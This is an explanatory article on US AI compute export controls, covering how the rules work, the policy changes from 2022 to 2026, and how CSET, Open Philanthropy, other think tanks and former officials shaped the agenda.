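# How advocacy networks and former officials shape AI compute policy agendas

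## What AI compute controls are and how issues reach the policy agenda

AI compute controls are government rules that restrict, license, track or set thresholds on access to the computing power used to train and run advanced AI models. This computing power, known as "compute", comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The United States has gone furthest with such rules. It has required licences for sales of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, and has widened, abandoned, relaxed and tightened its requirements since then, sometimes within a few months. People outside government worked for or against each of these changes: researchers at think tanks, the foundations that fund them, former officials, AI companies, and chipmakers, above all the American company Nvidia.

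Most compute controls so far are export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Two other kinds come up often. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. Location verification means technical checks that would let a seller or regulator confirm roughly where a chip is after its sale.

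### Why governments control chips

AI developers need compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them and send them across a border in seconds. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, and someone has to buy, ship, power and cool it.

Officials can also count chips and add up their computing power, while nobody has a comparable unit for training methods. The American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, widely used for AI training from 2023, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Officials can use this unit to set a ceiling for a whole country. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide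 licensing that the next administration dropped, allowed each country under its limits a cumulative 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies above 12 million TPP, or some 760 H100s.

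AI compute also has few suppliers. According to *Beyond Chips*, an analysis from American Action Forum, a centre-right Washington think tank, Nvidia accounted for 67% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google for 18% and Amazon for 11%. The United States, Europe and Japan contribute 89% of the value added in the industry that makes chipmaking machines. A government with influence over a few dozen companies in friendly countries therefore has influence over almost the whole supply. *Beyond Chips* adds that China already does well on data, manufacturing and skilled people, which leaves compute as one of the few inputs it lacks.

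All of this makes chips easier to control than the alternatives, but they are still hard to control. Controlled chips reach forbidden users through smuggling, resale or front companies, which is known as diversion, and the same analysts concede that enforcers cannot effectively track chips at scale. A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in another country, so that no chips cross a border. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank with its own project on chip exports, describes this as a path of least resistance. Better algorithms can also make up for some missing hardware, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown. The American Action Forum concludes that controls can slow China's progress but shouldn't be expected to stop it. That seems about right as a minimum claim, though supporters and opponents of controls disagree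 about how much the slowing is worth.

### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on chips. It keeps a list of goods, gives each class a code (advanced AI chips fall under 3A090), and states which destinations require a licence for that class. A company that wants to sell a listed chip to such a destination applies to BIS for one.

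The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Sellers still needed a licence and had to meet conditions, such as a cap on a product's shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers. But the default had changed, and the default decides most cases. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to a House Foreign Affairs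 Committee count reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

The licence requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, needs a licence just as its parent would. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises.

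The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. This matters because most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where an ordinary American export rule would not cover them. Suppose a Chinese firm designs its own AI chip and hires a foreign factory to produce it. The factory almost certainly uses American tools, so it may need a licence from BIS before it can deliver the chips. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, in this position in October 2023.

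### The main decisions since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). They restricted chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with each other. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that stayed below the limit on data exchange (Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, *Where the Chips Fall*, Center for Strategic and International Studies). A year later BIS dropped the data-exchange test, added one for processing power per unit of chip area, and put the redesigned chips under control. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia nonetheless designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The chip was briefly excluded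 from the Chinese market in 2025 (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

The remaining dates come from the law firm Perkins Coie's notes on the diffusion rule, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and the timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them | Bureau of Industry and Security |
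| October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip limits, catches the redesigned chips and extends restrictions to 43 more countries | CSIS |
| 13 January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration announces the AI diffusion rule: a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights (the learned numbers) of some closed models | Perkins Coie |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration imposes a licence requirement on the H20, which halts its sale to China | Becher |
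| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | The administration reverses itself on the H20 | Becher |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States | ABC News |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
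| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the remote-access rule: a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries | Morrison Foerster |

The November rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. It also formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, which had gone unenforced for eighteen months. A licence permits a sale, but whether the sale happens depends on others. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping H200-generation chips to China, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason, but Beijing had by then restricted imports of the chips, the article reports.

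Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the three would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. None of the bills had become law as of 5 December.

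### Agendas and decisions

A policy agenda is the set of problems and proposals that officials are seriously considering at a given time. A decision is a binding choice by someone with the authority to make it. Advocates can get an issue onto the agenda and still not get the decision they want. Chips came up when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, but the H200 approval that followed infuriated the people in Washington most worried about China. A decision can also come long after an issue reaches the agenda. Members of Congress were already discussing limits on remote access in January 2026, and the House passed a bill on it, but BIS did not act until November.

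It can also be unclear who made a decision. The November rule carries the name of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Anyone who traced the rule's origins through meetings at the Commerce Department might be looking at the wrong agency.

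Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how issues reach the policy agenda. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government in the late 1970s. It describes three streams that run mostly independently of one another. Problems come to officials' attention through events, statistics and complaints. Specialists circulate proposals, which they may revise for years before anyone in power wants one. Politics changes with elections, scandals and staff turnover. Occasionally the three streams meet and open a policy window, a short period in which people with a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem. The remote-access rule seems to fit at least the first two streams: Chinese firms' use of rented chips was the problem, and a licence requirement was the ready proposal.

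The Wall Street Journal drew the same connection, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), but it also called the rule "long-awaited". And federal investigators had been looking at Megaspeed since 2024, as ChinaTechNews.com's staff (2026), in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, relate from CNN's reporting. So the scandal may explain why the rule came out when it did and explain very little of what is in it. (Huang returned to the job before the month was out.)

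Kingdon also found that presidents, their appointees and prominent members of Congress do the most to determine which subjects get attention, while researchers, career officials and congressional staff do more to shape the policy options. If the same is true of chip controls, think tanks should have influenced mostly the details, such as which chips the controls cover and where a threshold is set.

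Paul Sabatier set out the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. It centers on coalitions of legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and companies who share basic beliefs about a policy and coordinate their work over a decade or more. Members will trade away a particular instrument fairly easily but seldom give up their view of what the problem is. The balance between coalitions usually shifts only after an outside shock or years of accumulated evidence. In the chip debate, people who believe that China must not have advanced American compute kept pressing their case through the reversals of 2025, while their preferred instrument grew from bans on shipments to include limits on rented access.

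Sabatier's framework fits AI chips less well than Kingdon's does. American controls on AI chips are only four years old, well short of the decade Sabatier's framework is meant to cover, and people who back the same bill may agree on nothing else. The looser term "advocacy network" is safer here because it covers people and organisations linked by funding, jobs or joint campaigns who promote related policies, whatever their private reasons.

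### Who wants what

Those private reasons divide the field into three groupings. Security-motivated groups back compute controls mainly to keep a military and economic lead over China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, stated their position when the remote-access rule came out, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

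Safety-motivated groups back controls mainly to reduce the danger of accidents, misuse or loss of control of AI. This can lead them to judge a bill's deadlines differently from other groups. The Chip Security Act, one of the measures under negotiation for the defence bill, would require exported chips to have a way of detecting diversion, such as location verification. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on a forum where many people worry about AI catastrophe, Rehman (2026) complains that some of the bill's deadlines fall later than very powerful AI is expected to arrive, by Rehman's own estimate. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, so the post is poor evidence about the bill, but it illustrates the concern well.

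The third group consists of chipmakers and officials who favour wide sales. They argue that American companies should supply the world, including China, because customers who can't buy American chips will build or buy alternatives. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology think the H200 policy fails by this standard, since it does not appear to have altered China's push to build its own chips. Supporters of wide sales can answer that years of controls didn't halt that push either, and may have encouraged it.

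One person can belong to more than one of these groups. A former defence official who fears both a Chinese lead and an uncontrollable AI system has both security and safety motives, and an official may want American chips in every friendly country and none in China. A person's employer does not determine their group either, since people at the same AI company, or in the same administration, can want the same rule for different reasons.

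## How funded research became proposals for chip controls

Kingdon's specialists work on their proposals for years before any official needs one, and chip controls developed in much the same way. Between January 2019 and March 2021, researchers at a new think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified the parts of the chip supply chain that the United States could usefully restrict and the legal tools for doing so. A commission that Congress had created then recommended very similar measures.

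The October 2022 rules didn't quite match what either of them had proposed. The rules covered both AI chips and the machines that make them, whereas CSET's researchers had wanted to restrict the machines and let China keep buying most of the chips.

### The money behind CSET

CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mostly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to launch the centre, through its programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains the reasons for the grant. Its staff worried about accidents and unintended arms races, and thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, which could make both worse. They thought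 better advice would help, and chose Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, to provide it. They wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left.

The export-control papers CSET later published fit oddly with its funder's concern about accidents. They argue mainly for keeping China dependent on chips from democracies and hardly mention accidents. The two positions are compatible, since someone who fears accidents may also think that a secure lead gives careful countries time to take precautions. But a reader who didn't know the funder would assume that security concerns motivated the papers.

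Press reports usually put Open Philanthropy's support for CSET at $97 million for 2019 to 2021. The funder's own records list the original $55 million, another $8 million in January 2021, and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021, for a total of $101.92 million. The August grant also appears in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021) from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The lower figure probably comes from adding the first grant to a $42 million increase that CSET announced. The dates are also slightly misleading, because CSET expected the money awarded in those years to last until 2025.

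Other funders gave far less. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, and its *Georgetown University* (2024) records another $275,000. On these figures, Open Philanthropy gave about 45 times as much as Hewlett.

Open Philanthropy probably did not buy the recommendations in any direct sense. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, said the funding let researchers choose their subjects "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". Open Philanthropy had also listed, among the risks of the grant, that CSET might attract regulation too early. Its influence came before any paper existed, when it picked the subject, the director and the scale. It also knew what kind of work it was funding, since the goals it recorded for CSET included writing briefings with practical policy options and preparing staff for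 key roles in the policy community.

Within a few years, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. The founding team included William Hannas, who had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Several early researchers later took government posts.

### From a comment letter to a list of machines

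CSET's grant funding seems to have paid more for developing its main proposal than for coming up with it. In 2018 Congress passed a law telling the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed export controls. The department then issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM), which asks for public comments before an agency drafts a rule. Matheny (2019) submitted the proposal in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* on 10 January 2019, seven weeks before Muehlhauser (2019) announced the centre in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.

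Matheny argued that controls on AI software would be easy to evade and hard to define in law, and would drive researchers away from American companies. He considered AI chips "not currently desirable points of export control" and thought the right target was the equipment for making them.

The argument is that if the United States stops selling chips to China but lets Chinese factories buy chipmaking machines, Chinese companies will have both a strong reason to make their own chips and the means to do it. Matheny's example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, so China used locally designed ones, and the supercomputer was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to Chinese chip designers, who also gained experience.

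If the United States instead blocked the chipmaking machines and sold the chips, Chinese buyers would have less reason to pay for a worse domestic chip, and China couldn't easily make a good one. Washington could still cut off a particular buyer, such as a military laboratory. The machines are also much easier to police than chips, because companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold about 94% of them, a single advanced lithography machine cost $120 million, and one is too large to smuggle in luggage.

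A year later, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020) made nearly the same case, but described AI chips as "not yet a promising target", explaining that chip controls could work only if controls on chipmaking equipment came early. This turned Matheny's objection into a question of order and left room for chip controls later. In the meantime, Flynn accepted narrow restrictions on particular users and uses.

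Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, did most of the technical work of determining which machines to control. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* identified lithography as the main bottleneck. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and finer patterns make more capable chips. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the machines China needed for features of 45 nanometres and below, so the United States could not act alone.

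In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Brookings Institution, 2020), Khan and Flynn turned this into a proposal officials could act on. The three governments already required licences for these machines but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn proposed refusing them by default, which needed no new law and hardly any new regulation.

They also estimated that China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after adjusting for the quality of the chips. The second estimate assumes that China loses every production line at 45 nanometres and below. It is best read as the most the policy could achieve if the three governments agreed, the existing machines wore out and China found no replacements.

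*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, October 2020) went through the control list item by item, so officials could look up what a new rule would have to change. The list included the most advanced lithography machines but not etching tools, another essential kind of equipment, or graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. A Chinese company that was not on a blacklist could buy the best GPUs available without a licence.

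Khan's longest statement of the case was CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published in January 2021. It called for a presumption of denial on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced type, and on argon fluoride immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and can still produce fairly advanced chips. It recommended the same for certain materials and software. For chips, it advised monitoring exports, restricting those that served military AI, nuclear weapons design, codebreaking or surveillance, and broadly permitting the rest.

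### The Commission's version

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Matheny was a member while also running CSET, so agreement between the two bodies was not independent confirmation. The Commission's March 2021 final report cites Khan's January paper in two of its notes on chipmaking equipment.

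NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the part of the report that turns its advice into tasks for particular departments, asks the Commerce and State Departments to align American, Dutch and Japanese policy on a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion lithography tools to China. It also includes a draft executive order on the principles for technology controls. The demand to restrict immersion tools was new. Governments were then holding back only EUV machines, as van Gerven's Dutch trade press article *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* pointed out.

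The Commission was much more cautious about chips. It warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" could substantially damage the American industry. For high-end AI chips above a performance threshold it did not specify, it proposed that companies selling to China certify that buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The companies would also report every sale to BIS each quarter. The Commission admitted that a determined adversary would get around such rules.

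| Proposal | Chipmaking equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | Control | Don't control for now |
| Flynn, February 2020 | Control strictly, and early | Not yet, apart from particular users and uses |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Deny licences for lithography at 45 nanometres and below | Keep selling for peaceful commercial use |
| CSET, January 2021 | Presumption of denial for EUV and immersion lithography, some materials and software | Monitor, restrict dangerous uses, permit the rest |
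| NSCAI, March 2021 | Presumption of denial for EUV and immersion lithography | Certification and quarterly sales reports for high-end chips |
| BIS rules, October 2022 | Licences for equipment used to make advanced chips | Licences for all advanced AI chips, with a presumption of denial |

The last two rows differ a great deal in the right-hand column, and The Wire China, a news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how this happened. Officials began with the equipment during the presidential transition, then extended the plan to the AI chips themselves. Some of those officials had come from CSET and the Commission, so the people who widened the proposal overlapped with the people who wrote it. The 2020 papers proposed the equipment controls, not the chip ban, and it is harder to say whether they caused the equipment controls.

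### Papers about making the controls hold

Once the rules existed, researchers mostly moved on from whether to control chips to how to prevent evasion of the controls. The broadest paper from this later work was *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI. They argued that the traits that make chips easier to control than data or algorithms would also let a government see who is building powerful AI, steer resources towards useful projects and enforce rules. They treated compute as a tool for governing AI in general, with China as only one application. They also warned that careless use of this tool could invade privacy and concentrate power.

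CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a more specific alternative to existing export controls, which was to build the control into the chip itself. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank on defence policy. It worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a smaller group that concentrates on AI. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers called existing export controls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution" because controls must be very broad to work, and broader controls do more harm to American companies and give other countries more reason to build supply chains without American suppliers.

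*Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), an article in Wired, describes one version in which a chip would need a licence that a government or international regulator renews periodically. If the regulator declined to renew it, the owner could no longer use the chip to train AI. Fist suggested that a regulator could also make permission to deploy a model depend on its score in a safety test, which no export control does.

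The proposed first steps were much more modest. Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Secure, Governable Chips* lists an executive order setting up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy chips that are more secure so that companies have a reason to develop them. In December 2024 Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri returned to the subject in a working paper. CNAS (2024) presented it mainly as a remedy for smuggling through shell companies, whereas the main selling point had previously been safety tests.

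In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), also from CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate rests on indirect evidence, such as press investigations, and the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom. It is reasonable support for the claim that smuggling is large enough to matter, but weak support for any particular number, including the median. Washington has since approved the sale of 879,000 chips to China, about six times the median estimate for a year's smuggling, though approved chips are not necessarily delivered.

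*The H20 Problem* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on innovation policy, examined a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China. The H20's fast memory made it good at inference (running a trained model to answer users), a strength that limits on processing power don't capture. The paper proposed export controls on the H20, which the Trump administration briefly imposed in 2025.

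Some proposals sought to change a single number in a regulation. An exception in the AI diffusion rule let companies in many countries import up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without the usual licence. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed cutting this to 200 in countries that officials suspected of passing chips on to China. Buyers could have the other 1,500 if the chips carried a new "High Security" certificate from BIS. In TPP, the unit BIS uses, the cap would drop from about 27 million to about 3 million. The proposal would give chipmakers a commercial reason to build in security, but it depends on the diffusion rule, which BIS has dropped.

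Officials who read several of these papers were also hearing from fewer independent voices than the number of papers suggested. Fist co-wrote three of the CNAS papers above, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was a partner on the first of them. This overlap doesn't make the work wrong.

The 2026 proposals return to chipmaking machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, credits the controls with keeping EUV machines out of China and Chinese AI companies short of compute. It also finds a critical gap in the 2022 rules. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and its main customer, Huawei, have been acquiring older DUV immersion machines and adapting them. The paper proposes defining controlled tools by what they can do, applying a presumption of denial to all of China instead of to named companies, and stopping foreign engineers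 from servicing the machines already there.

In 2021, Khan and the Commission had asked for a countrywide presumption of denial on immersion lithography. If the American Enterprise Institute is right about the gap, BIS adopted the broad chip controls that CSET had advised against for the time being and did not finish the equipment controls that CSET had put first.

Other groups want a complete ban. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from another conservative organisation, calls for an end to all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CNAS (2026) gives a newer reason for holding chips back, which is that factories can't expand fast enough to meet demand, so every chip sent to China is one that an American company or an ally doesn't get. This argument would hold even if China had no military use for the chips, though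 it weakens once supply catches up.

### The case against broad chip controls

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) presents the opposing view. It was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank on technology policy. ITIF supports keeping advanced AI out of the Chinese military but thinks closing off the whole Chinese market would do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. It adds to the chipmakers' case for wide sales by arguing that companies need worldwide revenue to pay for research on the next generation of chips. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restriction on the H20 alone.

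ITIF and the Institute for Progress mostly agree about the H20 itself, which ITIF describes as comparable to the H100, with slightly more memory. The Institute for Progress sees that as the reason to control the chip, while ITIF argues that a ban punishes a company for designing a product to fit the rules.

ITIF's evidence that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is weaker than it looks. Its main example is Huawei, which had its Ascend 910 chip made in Taiwan in 2019, moved production to mainland China after American restrictions, and was making an improved version there by 2022. Huawei did replace a foreign supplier under pressure, but that pressure came from measures aimed at the company in 2019 and 2020, before the general chip controls that ITIF is criticising.

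ITIF, which opposes chip controls, also praises the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced chipmaking equipment, because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." Flynn's 2020 research, which supporters of chip controls like to cite, took more or less the same position, that controls should focus on the equipment rather than the chips.

Some critics reject even that. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that restrictions on equipment have pushed Chinese factories to replace American machines with ones from China or other countries. American toolmakers lose revenue, and with it money for research. But another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, notes that a Chinese government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology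 as early as 2006, and that Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the controls. So China would have pursued self-sufficiency in any case. The controls may still have made it try harder, or made Chinese factories more willing to buy Chinese equipment, and neither paper can show what would have happened without them.

### Who pays for which side

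Open Philanthropy funds several of the groups that favour controls, including CSET. In 2025 it recommended $11.51 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, which copies the funder's description. It has also supported the Institute for Progress and paid for outreach on an earlier CNAS report about the dangers of pursuing technological superiority. CNAS also takes money from technology and defence companies. On the other side, ITIF has technology companies among its supporters, and CSIS takes contributions from companies and governments.

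Funding for the side that favours controls is much easier to trace, because Open Philanthropy publishes individual grants with amounts and often reasons. A company's yearly contribution to a think tank usually appears only as a name on a donor list, if at all. This can make that side look more heavily funded than it is, so counting published grants is a poor way to compare the two.

Funding also predicts conclusions less well than one might expect. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET researchers funded by Open Philanthropy warned that broad chip controls would reduce American companies' sales and lead China to do without American suppliers. ITIF, which has corporate supporters, made the same argument in 2025. The funders may well influence which questions get studied and by how many people, but they don't seem to have determined the conclusions.

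### The campaign for public compute

Universities used research and advocacy to ask for more compute rather than limits on it. In 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a national cloud that would give academics the computing power only large companies could afford, and more than twenty universities joined them. Congress created a task force to plan it as the National AI Research Resource, and in 2023 the task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024. In its 2026 paper on scarce chips, CNAS asked Congress for much more money for the resource because rising prices may shut researchers out. Like chip controls, the idea has had respectable sponsors, a law and a detailed plan, but it has moved more slowly. One likely reason is that a public computing service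 needs funding from Congress every year, while BIS can change a licensing policy without asking Congress for money.

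## How researchers and investors entered government

Some of the researchers who first proposed chip controls later worked in the White House and helped write them. After January 2025, people from venture capital held comparable posts, and the controls loosened. Critics have accused both groups of bringing outside money and interests into government. Those accusations are hard to judge without knowing how each person entered government, because the legal routes differ in who pays the newcomers and who supervises them.

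### Four routes in

Political appointment is the most familiar route. The president or a department head picks someone, the government pays the salary, and whoever picked them can usually fire them. The Wire China reports that in April 2025 Donald Trump fired David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), months after appointing him.

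The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks for posts that are hard to fill. The home institution typically keeps paying the specialist's salary and benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), and the government may reimburse it. Specialists take instructions from the agency and can return to their old jobs afterwards.

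Funded fellowships are similar, except that a nonprofit recruits people specifically for government work and its donors cover the cost. The same Act allows this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

A special government employee may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365. Any day on which the employee is paid or does more than trivial work counts toward that limit. The ethics rules are looser because the work is supposed to be temporary. Special government employees can keep a private job, and a private employer can pay them for hours spent on government business. Eight members of Congress described these rules in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

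| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | The government | The president or the head of the agency | David Feith |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home institution, which the government may reimburse | The host agency | Ben Buchanan |
| Funded fellowship | A nonprofit and its donors | The host office | Horizon Institute fellows |
| Special government employee | The government, a private employer or both | The host agency, within the 130-day limit | David Sacks |

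No donor or company formally directs the work of people who enter government by these routes. Critics worry instead about the interests newcomers bring with them, such as a job to return to or shares they own.

### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. By 2021, four other people from CSET or the National Security Commission on AI had also joined the administration. Ben Buchanan had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written CSET reports on chips, and Chris McGuire had led research at the Commission. They and other CSET alumni worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office.

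Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed their work on export controls. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy because he got the departments to cooperate. Commerce writes export rules, but Defense, Energy and State also have a say, and a rule this large needed all four. A former Commerce official said the team used existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go."

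Much of the stretching involved the foreign direct product rule. The first Trump administration had used it in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. Biden's staff planned to use it to keep advanced AI chips out of all of China, whoever made them. The plan was well advanced by the end of 2021. At a Christmas party that year, with Russian troops gathering on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States wouldn't do the same to Russia, according to two people familiar with the matter. The United States did so immediately after Russia invaded in February 2022, more than seven months before the China rules came out.

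Biden asked for narrow controls. Former officials recall him telling the team to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical", and Sullivan spoke of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. But on broader economic and technological competition with China, Biden told his team to "go for the jugular", according to four people with knowledge of his instructions.

Biden's officials could fairly call the resulting rules narrow because they covered few products, but the rules applied to every buyer in China, civilian or military. Doug O'Laughlin, of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, said one of the biggest surprises was that the United States would stop selling AI chips to China altogether.

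Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but BIS did not publish them until October. His officials wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls, and talks with them moved slowly. Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, and officials hoped to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. Later that month officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China.

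BIS released the full rules on 7 October without the allies. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," said Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS. By the end of January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to follow.

This looks a lot like one of Kingdon's policy windows, where a proposal is already finished when an event creates an opening for it. One former official told The Wire China that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" but denied that the controls were a direct response to it.

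It is less clear how much depended on these five people. The first Trump administration had already blacklisted Huawei, extended American rules to foreign factories and pressed the Dutch to hold back their most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire himself credits that administration with showing that the legal tools existed. The Biden administration would probably have restricted something even without anyone from CSET. The newcomers probably made the work faster and more precise, because they had spent two years or more studying which chips and machines mattered.

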